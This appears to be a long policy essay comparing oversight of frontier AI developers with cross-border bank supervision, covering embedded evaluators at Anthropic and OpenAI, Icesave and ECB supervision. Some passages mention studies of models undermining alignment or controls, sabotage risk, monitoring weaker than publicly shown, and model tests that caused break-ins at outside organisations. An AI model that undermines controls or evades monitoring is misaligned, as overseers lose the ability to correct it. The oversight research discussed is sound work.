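In autumn 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can look for information instead of waiting to receive it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets such as how much computing power it uses. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

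Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but it cannot veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with a narrower task. Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends.

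| Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with broad access | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
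| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

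Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has only six weeks for its pilot assessment with OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the pilot's staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. Its complete findings, including those it cannot publish, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

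Critics consider this much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

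The restriction on conversations seems particularly harmful. At Danske, the decisive report came from an employee who had noticed something no supervisor had asked about. An evaluator limited to an agreed list of files and people can answer the agreed questions well and still miss what worries the staff.

### What METR learned from unpublished material

METR had seen some of Anthropic's confidential material before it received the new access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) drew on an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6 and described five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

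A review published on 20 October shows how much difference such material can make. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

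The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Outsiders cannot judge by how much, because the examples remain confidential.

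Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Like the host supervisor's "sound", the public wording was accurate but left out what the reader most needed to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

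Preparing material for an outsider can also help a company find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' tests, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth, from January, while gathering records to give to METR. Its original search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

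Evaluators cannot count on a developer knowing its own weaknesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) states that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. If a regulator had asked during those eleven months whether the filters were running, Anthropic would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer.

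Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to relying on private reviews. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it depends on judgements based on evidence nobody else can see. This is a strong argument for publishing any evidence that would not help an attacker. For evidence that would, several reviewers with the same access would be better than one, because they could at least disagree with each other.

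### Whether any of this reaches a hospital or bank regulator

So far, little information reaches the authorities that need it. Hospital and bank regulators can read the published reports like anyone else, but those reports mostly concern sabotage, deception and the speed of AI research. Most of the agreed tasks don't cover whether a model gives in to a nurse's guess. Transluce might find such a fault, because it will review tests for manipulation. If it found the fault only in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee but could not publish the result, so the hospital would have no warning when the model was released.

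Governments can get deep access when they ask for it to address a particular danger. In 2025 OpenAI gave unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, and model variants with some protections removed, to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety-monitoring models. But it is not a regulator, and it was not looking for errors in triage or lending. No medical or banking authority is known to have comparable access to a frontier developer.

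Letting sectoral authorities add questions to an evaluator's work would be a simple improvement. A medical authority could supply emergency cases that include a nurse's mistaken guess, and METR or Apollo could test a model on them before release. The authority would receive only the error rates, so the developer's secrets would stay inside the company. The developer would have to agree to this, or an authority such as the AI Office would have to use its legal powers to run the cases itself.

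### A timed exercise

Regulators could measure how well information reaches the right authority by tracking reports of one harmless fault. A developer would prepare a test copy of a model that agrees too readily with its user. A software company would run the copy on old emergency cases and a bank would run it on old loan applications, so no patient or borrower would be affected. Their staff would know that an exercise was due within three months, but not when it would start or what to look for.

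Observers would then record how long it took for the software company to suspect the model, the developer to confirm the fault, the AI Office to hear of it and the German banking supervisor to warn the bank. By law, a maker of medical software can take 15 days to report an incident, and the AI Office has 30 days to give a national authority information about the model. So 45 days could pass before anyone has to consider the bank, and there is no deadline for warning it.

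Some participants should receive an unaltered model, to test whether the system raises false alarms. The organisers would also need to repeat the exercise with perhaps ten different faults, since one quick success could be luck. Bank supervisors have some practice with this kind of test, as their cooperation agreements can include joint exercises on preventing and handling crises, according to VoxEU.

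Where the message stopped would matter more than the total time it took. If the software company never suspected the model, notice of updates would help more than a new authority. If the AI Office knew within days but could not legally tell the banking supervisor, lawmakers should change the secrecy rules. If a home authority received a result that embarrassed a local developer, observers could compare what the authority learned with what it told the other authorities. A large difference would mean that Holthausen and Rønde's problem exists in AI oversight too, and would strengthen the case for letting host authorities examine models themselves.

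## Whether a home authority protects people in other countries

Even if every message in that exercise arrives on time and the American authority learns that the faulty update is harming patients in France and borrowers in Germany, it still has to decide whether the harm justifies stopping the update.

Suppose withdrawing the update would cost the developer $60 million in lost sales and prevent $100 million of harm. If everyone's losses count, withdrawal is clearly right. But only $30 million of the harm would fall on Americans, while the developer's owners and staff are nearly all American. An authority that counts only Americans' losses would therefore weigh $30 million of harm against about $60 million in lost sales, and would not act.

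An authority that counts only gains and losses to Americans might still have the update withdrawn. If the harm would drive away foreign customers and cost the developer another $40 million, withdrawal would save Americans $70 million, which is more than it would cost them. The authority would also act if foreigners owned 70% of the developer, because withdrawal would then cost Americans only $18 million, less than the harm it would spare them. In principle, the other countries could pay for the withdrawal. They would gain $70 million from it, so any payment between $30 million and $70 million would leave both sides better off. But a French health minister, for example, seems unlikely to pay an American company to remove a fault.

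### What banks in the financial crisis suggest

Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014) apply this reasoning to banks in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*. In their numerical example, scaled up here, a bank has €100 million of assets, funded by €90 million of deposits and €10 million of its owners' money. If the bank carries on and succeeds, it will be worth €108.5 million. If it fails, it will be worth nothing, and the failure will do another €50 million of damage to borrowers and the wider economy. A supervisor who steps in now can recover the full €100 million.

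A supervisor who counts the gains and losses of everyone affected should step in once the chance of failure passes 5.4%. The owners would rather wait, because they keep the whole gain if the bank succeeds and lose only their €10 million if it fails. Depositors and borrowers bear the rest of the loss. A supervisor who counts only people at home will therefore act sooner if the owners are foreign, and later if the depositors and borrowers are.

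| Type of bank | Chance of failure at which the home supervisor steps in |
|---|---|
| Entirely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half of deposits foreign | 7.5% |
| Half of lending foreign | 6.4% |
| Half of ownership foreign | 2.8% |
| Half of deposits and lending foreign, all owners domestic | 9.6% |
| Half of all three foreign | 5.4% |

The first four rows are from Beck and colleagues, and the last two follow from their formula. The last row shows that a bank can be very international without distorting its supervisor's decisions, as long as the same share of its gains and losses falls abroad.

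An American-owned developer with users all over the world looks most like the fifth row, which has the most lenient supervisor. But the model is not a general argument for giving host authorities more power, because it also predicts that a country with many users and no owners will be too strict. Such a country might block a useful AI model because owners elsewhere would lose the profits.

To test the theory, Beck and colleagues collected data on 55 banks in 15 countries. Authorities had intervened in each bank between 2007 and 2009, mostly with a rescue. The researchers measured how long the authorities had waited by the price of insuring the bank's debt three days before the intervention. A high price meant investors already thought the bank was in serious trouble. The price averaged about 4.2% of the insured debt per year and ranged from 0.5% to 36%.

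The results fit the theory. When the authorities intervened, the insurance price was about 11% higher for a bank whose foreign share of deposits and lending was ten percentage points higher than that of an otherwise similar bank, for example 4.4% instead of 4%. The price was about 9% lower for a bank whose foreign ownership was ten points higher. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for possible differences between these banks and 40 others in which the authorities had not intervened.

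This is reasonable evidence that the bias exists, but a poor guide to its size. Governments often chose the intervention date for several banks at once. BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Crédit Agricole's investment bank all have the date 20 October 2008, so differences between their insurance prices that week can't reflect three separate judgements by a French supervisor. The link between foreign business and late intervention appears only after adjusting for factors such as bank size. The sample also includes the three big Icelandic banks, which had some of the highest prices, so Iceland's experience is not independent support for the result.

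### How Icesave came to depend on Iceland

Landsbanki, one of those three banks, began taking savings from the British public over the internet in October 2006, under the name Icesave. It already owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank, whose staff ran the accounts day to day, but it put the deposits in its London branch. The Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of the Icelandic parliament's inquiry into the crash, explains that money was easier to move to the rest of the group from a branch than from a subsidiary. British rules on large exposures would have limited such transfers from a subsidiary.

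Because Landsbanki ran Icesave through a branch, Iceland's financial regulator was responsible for supervising it, and Iceland's guarantee fund was responsible for roughly the first €20,000 of each saver's deposits. By law the fund had to hold only 1% of the deposits it guaranteed. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was still supposed to supervise the branch's liquidity, the task the 1975 Concordat had given host supervisors. But the FSA had granted Landsbanki a concession that let the parent bank manage the branch's liquidity under Icelandic supervision.

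By mid-2007 Landsbanki's London branch held £5.5 billion of deposits, while Iceland's central bank had £1.2 billion in foreign currency reserves. The inquiry concluded that the central bank could not have rescued Landsbanki with emergency loans, according to Global Insolvency's *Seeds Of Iceland's Crisis Sown Years Before Crash*.

Between February and April 2008, British savers withdrew about a fifth of their money from Icesave, the savings accounts that Iceland's Landsbanki offered through a British branch. British regulators pressed the bank to move the accounts into a British subsidiary. Once the withdrawals stopped, Landsbanki told the Financial Services Authority that the move was now only a medium- to long-term objective, according to Cayman Compass' *Iceland bank meltdown under microscope*. On 29 May it began taking Icesave deposits in Amsterdam, also through a branch. Its rival Kaupthing,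 which had faced similar publicity about Iceland's guarantee fund, had put its British internet accounts in a subsidiary.

Beck and colleagues think the Icelandic supervisors' late intervention fits their theory, because the banks had many foreign depositors and borrowers but almost entirely Icelandic owners. The inquiry also heard evidence for a simpler explanation, that officials lacked information about the deposits. The chairman of the central bank's governors testified that they had not realised until well into 2008 that some Icesave money was going to Iceland. Another governor regretted that the central bank had stopped collecting detailed figures on deposits in each branch.

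The delay was also disastrous for Icelanders, so it is unlikely to have been a calculated attempt to put them first. Weak incentives and missing information probably reinforced each other, since an authority has less reason to collect data on savers it does not answer to.

### The collapse and the bill

On 3 October 2008 the FSA issued an order that in practice froze the London branch's assets. The Icesave websites stopped working on 6 October, and Landsbanki collapsed the next day. Iceland's parliament had just passed an emergency law letting the government set up new banks. Between 9 and 22 October, the Icelandic authorities moved Landsbanki's domestic deposits into one of them and left the British and Dutch deposits in the failed bank.

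Britain froze Landsbanki's assets on 8 October 2008 under the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, without waiting for Iceland to decide what to do about the bank's depositors in Britain. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013) records that the order lasted until June 2009 and at first also covered funds relating to Landsbanki that Iceland's central bank and financial regulator held in Britain.

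Iceland deeply resented the order. According to the Government of Iceland (2009), its ambassador wrote to every member of both houses of the British Parliament, stressing the Treasury Committee's view that the freeze had made Britain an active participant in Iceland's crisis. The freeze was possible because a branch has assets that the host country can seize, whereas a developer that serves a country over the internet may have none there.

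The British authorities compensated ordinary Icesave savers in full, and the Dutch government paid up to €100,000 per depositor. Both governments then sought repayment from Iceland, but Icelandic voters rejected the proposed terms in two referendums (Business Recorder, *Iceland fully reimburses Britain for Icesave collapse*).

Most of the money eventually came from winding up Landsbanki. The Dutch central bank had recovered its outlay by August 2014, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Exemptions and foreign exchange transactions related to Icesave* (2015). HM Treasury's *UK authorities receive final payment from Icesave* (2016) reports that Britain had paid out £4.5 billion and received £4.6 billion by January 2016, a total return of about 2%, although some of the money came back earlier. Iceland's guarantee fund settled the remaining claims for 20 billion krónur, or about €140 million,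 according to The Peninsula.

British and Dutch taxpayers thus fared much better than they could have expected in 2008. But the Dutch had carried the risk for nearly six years, and the British for more than seven, because of a bank their own authorities had not been responsible for supervising.

### The EFTA Court's ruling

Iceland is not in the EU, but it belongs to the single market and had adopted the EU's directive on deposit guarantees. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein follow single-market rules, took Iceland to court. It argued that Iceland had to make sure Icesave savers received the directive's minimum of €20,000 each within the time limits, and that Iceland had discriminated against them.

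The EFTA Court dismissed the whole case on 28 January 2013. Its press release, *Judgment in Case E-16/11 EFTA Surveillance Authority v Iceland (“Icesave”)* (2013), summarises the reasons. The directive required a country to have a guarantee scheme, but did not oblige the state to ensure payment when a crisis on this scale left the scheme unable to pay. Savers could sue the scheme, but the directive gave them no claim against the state.

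The discrimination argument failed partly because of timing. The directive's protection began only on 27 October, when Iceland's regulator declared that Landsbanki could not repay its depositors. By then the domestic deposits were already in the new bank, so the directive had never applied to them. The Surveillance Authority had also limited its case to the minimum payment, so the court did not have to decide whether Iceland should have treated foreign savers as well as it treated its own.

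Iceland's case is a warning to anyone relying on a home authority's promises to foreigners. Iceland had accepted a legal duty in advance, and the guaranteed amount was public. But the directive barely addressed what would happen if the guarantee fund ran out of money, which was when foreigners most needed the guarantee. A law telling an American regulator to "take account of" foreign users would leave a much larger gap.

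Iceland was also an extreme case because it could not easily have paid. By March 2009, 93% of its commercial banking sector had failed. The United States has far more money and expertise, so with frontier AI, the home country's willingness to protect foreigners is a greater concern than its ability to do so.

### Who could test Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at hacking that it threatened cybersecurity worldwide. The company gave a preview to a small group instead of releasing the model publicly, so that the group could fix weaknesses in their software first. The group consisted mainly of American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, along with some government agencies (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

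Foreign authorities were in a difficult position because attackers who obtained Mythos, or built a similar model, could use it against a bank in Frankfurt as easily as one in New York, but the Frankfurt bank could not use Mythos to look for its own weaknesses.

The European Commission tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 11 May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had met Anthropic four or five times but still had no access. OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing its cybersecurity model with the AI Office and with European businesses and governments. According to Schaefer, the US government had so far opposed wider access to Mythos because of security concerns. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see.

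The EU's central regulator had little leverage. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until August. Even then, they apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, so they may not reach a developer that keeps its model out of Europe.

Host supervisors could still put pressure on their own banks. On 29 May the ECB told euro area banks to fix their technology faster because of AI, while American regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). The ECB's advice was sensible, but a bank without the model would have a harder time working out which of its thousands of programs to fix first.

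In June the US government tightened access to Mythos by blocking people who were not American citizens, according to CSIS. In mid-July only a few banks in Britain had it, mainly the local arms of American banks. Large British banks still had no clear date for getting access, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*英国银行无缘顶级AI安全模型Mythos 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟*, 2026).

Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the British government's adviser on AI in banking, responded that Britain urgently needed its own AI infrastructure and models. Rees and the head of AI at Lloyds also proposed that regulators treat the most important AI companies as critical third parties. That would give the Bank of England more say over services that British banks already buy, but it might not entitle those banks to a model that a company refuses to sell them.

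In August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of frontier AI. He considered its effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern and asked governments to make supporting the safe and responsible release of models a priority. He also said that banks and the technology suppliers they share should be able to withstand attacks and recover from them. The board's announcement (Financial Stability Board, 2026) did not mention equal access for foreign banks. The board said it was considering what it could do within its mandate, which gives it no authority over the American government.

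Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. By December, foreign organisations therefore had a clearer route to access than the Commission had found in May. But an application can be refused, and the British and European authorities still had no agreed right to access the next such model.

### Reasons to keep the model restricted

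Anthropic and the US government had good reasons to be careful. Each additional user creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse access. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting this happen. The chance of at least one such failure is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 92% with 500. The real risks would differ between organisations, but a developer could reasonably begin with a few that it knew well.

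Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record. On this view, the Commission's inexperience counted against it more than being foreign did.

A restricted release can also protect people who never get the model, because when Apple repairs a flaw in its phones, European owners receive the same repair. A restricted release does less for old software that a European bank wrote for itself. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, pointed to the financial sector's ageing systems as a particular danger.

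It is hard to tell how much the home country's interests affected these decisions. Most American companies did not get the April preview either. Anthropic had clashed with the US government over military uses of its models, so it was hardly acting on the government's behalf. The situation in London in July suggests more of an influence, because American and British banks there use the same payment systems and answer to the same regulators. Still, an American bank that already had Mythos at its head office might simply have extended it to London.

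The June restriction is the clearest sign of a preference for Americans, since it sorted people by citizenship rather than by how carefully they would handle the model. Governments do have a practical reason to use citizenship, because they can usually investigate and prosecute their own citizens more easily than people abroad.

### Why the remedies for Icesave would not have helped

Icesave's customers needed protection from a product that a foreign company had sold them, whereas European banks wanted access to Mythos, which a foreign company had withheld, because others might use it against them. Ring-fencing could have helped Icesave's customers, since a British subsidiary would have kept more of the money under British control. It does nothing for a country that has no copy of the model. A threat to block Mythos would also have been useless, because Europeans were already unable to use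 it.

The home authority's incentives can lead it to allow too little or too much. Suppose that giving foreign banks access to a model adds $20 million to expected American losses from leaks and prevents $50 million in damage from attacks, only $5 million of it American. An authority that counts only American losses would refuse access. In the example of the faulty update, the same authority allowed too much.

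This flexibility is a weakness of the argument as well as a strength. If a home authority can be called selfish whether it permits a model or restricts it, foreigners can attribute any decision they dislike to selfishness. The explanation needs to be tested against evidence that could show it is wrong.

### A test on the next restricted model

The best opportunity would be the next model that a developer considers too dangerous to release widely. Before such a model arrives, the developer, the US government and several host authorities could sign binding terms of access. The terms would set security standards for banks and public bodies that want the model. Any foreign organisation that met them would get access within, say, 14 days of the first comparable American organisation. A refusal would need written reasons, and a multinational panel could overturn it.

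Observers could then compare waiting times. Suppose 20 American banks and 20 foreign banks pass the same security inspection. If the typical American bank waits 10 days and the typical foreign bank waits 90 days, concern about careless users cannot explain the gap. If both wait about 10 days, the claim that the home country favours its own banks is much weaker, even if many other foreign banks have failed the inspection.

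A similar comparison would work for products already on sale abroad. Researchers could compare how long a home authority takes to act on serious faults when the reported victims are mostly at home and when they are mostly abroad. The faults would have to be similar in severity and supported by equally good evidence, and collecting enough of them might take years.

The American government would probably insist on a right to suspend access on national security grounds. If that right were unlimited, the terms would have the same defect as the deposit directive, and would fail in the situation foreigners wanted them for. As a compromise, the government could be allowed to suspend access for 30 days at a time, provided the developer offers to run the model on foreign banks' software itself and send each bank the weaknesses it finds. The model would stay in the United States, but the banks would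 have to trust an American company with their code.

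## Whether central supervisors are stricter than local ones

An authority can also be too lenient towards a company whose failure would mainly hurt people in its own area. If the biggest bank in a depressed town is weak, a local supervisor may give it another year to recover, because closing it would cost jobs and loans nearby. A supervisor in a distant capital has less to lose and may act sooner. Economists who have tested this mostly find that central supervisors are stricter. They also find that a strict supervisor may know less about its banks, and that banks move risk to where it has no oversight.

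### Two examiners for the same American bank

American banks can partly choose their supervisor by choosing a state or a national charter. If state-supervised banks get better ratings, the state examiners may be more lenient or the banks may be sounder, and a simple comparison of ratings does not show which.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a fixed inspection schedule. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting most state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Whose turn it is doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so the researchers could compare the same bank under state and federal examiners.

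Each inspection ends with a score from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, the average score rose by about 0.07 at a federal inspection and fell by about 0.05 at the state inspection that followed. If banks were simply getting worse, their scores would have risen at both. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. Federal and state examiners differed most in their marks for management, where they have the most room for judgement.

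After federal inspections, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, although their lending grew no more slowly. Some began to adjust in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the difference in scores.

The federal examiners' stricter ratings were not necessarily more accurate. But banks that they had rated more harshly than state examiners had were later more likely to be on the list of problem banks. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a bank gets onto the list by scoring 4 or 5, and that score is also an examiner's opinion. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures, which is stronger evidence, though other differences between states could partly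 explain this.

The rotation covered only banks that had scored 1 or 2 at their last inspection, and most were small. In 1996 the average bank in the sample had assets of $95 million if the FDIC was its federal supervisor and $160 million if the Federal Reserve was. The study therefore provides excellent evidence about examiners and ordinary banks, but little about very large banks.

The leniency of state examiners is much better established than its causes. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were much more lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap by about half. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were less lenient. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets made no clear difference. An earlier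 version of the paper, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), named capture by the industry as a partial cause, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption as a cause, including the hope of a job at a bank.

Before the rotation began, both examiners normally oversaw these banks in every cycle. Once they alternated, the banks' scores improved relative to similar banks under purely federal supervision, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Alternating reduced paperwork, but it also seems to have weakened the stricter examiner's influence.

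### What changed when the ECB took over

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares how central and national supervisors treated loans to the same German company after the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in 2014. The study covers 43 German banks that use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. Of these, 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with the German authorities. Supervisors approve and check these models, so they have considerable influence over the models' results.

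Suppose a manufacturer owes €10 million to a large bank and €10 million to a small one. If a bank's model gives its loan a risk weight of 50%, the loan counts as €5 million, and the bank needs €400,000 of capital to meet the 8% minimum. After the ECB took over supervision of the large banks, their risk weights for the same borrower rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those of small banks. At 57%, the loan would need €456,000 of capital. Actual losses on the loans did not change in the same way, so the ECB seems to have required more capital for the same risk.

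Large and small banks differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared banks of similar size that were all under the ECB. If a German bank has subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, its supervisory team includes people from those countries, so a smaller share of the team is German. Banks with a smaller share of German supervisors also reported higher risk weights.

The study also found that German supervision had been biased toward large banks. Before the change, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same borrower, yet their loss rates on those loans were 0.6 points higher. The difference in risk weights disappeared under the ECB. Banks with heavy losses had received no special treatment, so Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the German authorities were acting in their own interest, for instance with future jobs in mind,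 rather than protecting the local economy. The American study suggests the opposite motive. The German evidence on motives is indirect, since large banks may have employed better specialists to defend their models.

Stricter supervision came with some loss of accuracy in the large banks' risk models. A good risk model gives higher default probabilities to the borrowers who later default. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models at banks under German supervision improved from 0.52 to 0.58, while those at the larger banks under the ECB fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61. The large banks' models were still more accurate, but their lead had narrowed.

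Some of the risky lending also moved to small banks, which the ECB did not directly supervise. Large banks cut their lending by about 10% relative to small banks lending to the same company. Small banks are easier to close if they fail, but they often manage risk less well.

*Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2020) finds a more favourable pattern in the euro area, using loan records from 15 European credit registers. Supranational supervision reduced lending to companies with high credit risk and increased it to companies with no overdue loans. This suggests the ECB made banks choose borrowers more carefully, rather than merely demanding more capital from every bank.

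The newest study, *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026), covers banks in 18 euro area countries from 2010 to 2021, including 126 under the ECB. The ECB-supervised banks had more capital relative to their risks, were further from insolvency and had steadier loan growth. The steadying effect was stronger in countries whose supervisors had less training beforehand, which agrees with the American findings. As a check, the researchers treated some other large banks as if they had moved to the ECB, and found no effect. They still call their results descriptive, not causal, because banks do not come under the ECB at random.

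### Cooperation agreements in 93 countries

Most countries will never share a supervisor, so it also matters whether looser cooperation makes banks safer. In *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner collected agreements between supervisors in 4,278 pairs of countries from 1995 to 2013. The agreements ranged from promises to share information to a common supervisor. By 2013, only about 12% of the pairs had an agreement of any kind.

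For each of 197 international banks, the researchers calculated the share of its foreign business in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with its home supervisor. They compared this share with the bank's Z-score, which is the sum of its return on assets and its equity as a share of assets, divided by the standard deviation of that return. A bank with a 1% return, 9% equity and a standard deviation of 0.5% scores 20. The higher the score, the larger the shock it would take to make the bank insolvent.

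A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with a 24% higher Z-score, which would raise this bank's score from 20 to about 25. Countries that cooperate may have safer banks for other reasons, so the researchers also predicted cooperation from how similarly two countries voted at the United Nations, and the result held. However, they found no information for 880 pairs of countries and assumed that those pairs had no agreement.

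The effect was concentrated among the smaller international banks. The largest may be too complex for cooperation to help much, or they may have more places to move their risks. *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) found evidence for the second explanation in data on 268 agreements. When agreements covered a banking group's business in some countries, the group moved lending and risk to subsidiaries in others. On average, this distorted a country's foreign lending by 21%.

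In a review of this research, Beck (2025) reports that banking groups move less risk to a country with strict supervision of its own, or one that joins the cooperation. Beck favours a common supervisor where one country's bank failures would badly hurt others and the countries want similar things. A common policy may suit neither country if they want different things. AI meets the first condition better than the second, because a faulty update spreads everywhere at once, while governments disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

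### Why a stricter centre may learn less

*Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2020) considers a central supervisor that makes decisions but relies on local supervisors to collect information. Its argument depends on what a local supervisor gains by collecting that information.

In an invented example, investigating a bank costs the local supervisor €1 million. There is a 10% chance that the bank is failing, in which case closing it would save the local economy €15 million, and a 20% chance that it is only shaky. The central supervisor would close a shaky bank, but the local one would not, because closure would cost the local economy €10 million. Nobody has grounds to close the bank without an investigation.

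If the local supervisor makes the decision, it investigates, because the expected saving of €1.5 million exceeds the cost. If the centre decides, an investigation also carries a 20% chance of losing €10 million, an expected loss of €2 million. The local supervisor then does better not to investigate, so even a failing bank stays open. Here the local supervisor avoids gathering information, rather than slanting its reports as it does in Holthausen and Rønde's model.

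A tougher central supervisor has the opposite effect on banks, which may take fewer risks because they expect harsher treatment if someone finds a problem. Carletti and colleagues conclude that centralisation can make banks either safer or riskier. Tröger raised a similar concern in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2013), before the ECB took over supervision. He worried that the plan focused too much on disciplining national supervisors and gave them too little incentive to do their part.

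Evidence from elsewhere supports the worry about distance and shows that local supervisors are not always more lenient than central ones. Baum and colleagues cite an American study in which banks became more likely to fail after their supervisor closed nearby field offices, and a Chinese study in which moving supervision from the national to the city level increased enforcement.

The AI Office could face the same difficulty with the triage tool. A French medical authority that values the tool might not look hard for faults if it expected the AI Office to respond by withdrawing the model altogether. It would have more reason to investigate if it knew it would have a say in the remedy.

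### How companies respond to a stricter supervisor

In *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth start with the case where nobody monitors an international bank closely enough. Suppose proper checks on a foreign business would cost €3 million and save the home and host countries €2 million each. Neither country would pay for the checks alone, but a joint supervisor would, because the two countries together would save €4 million.

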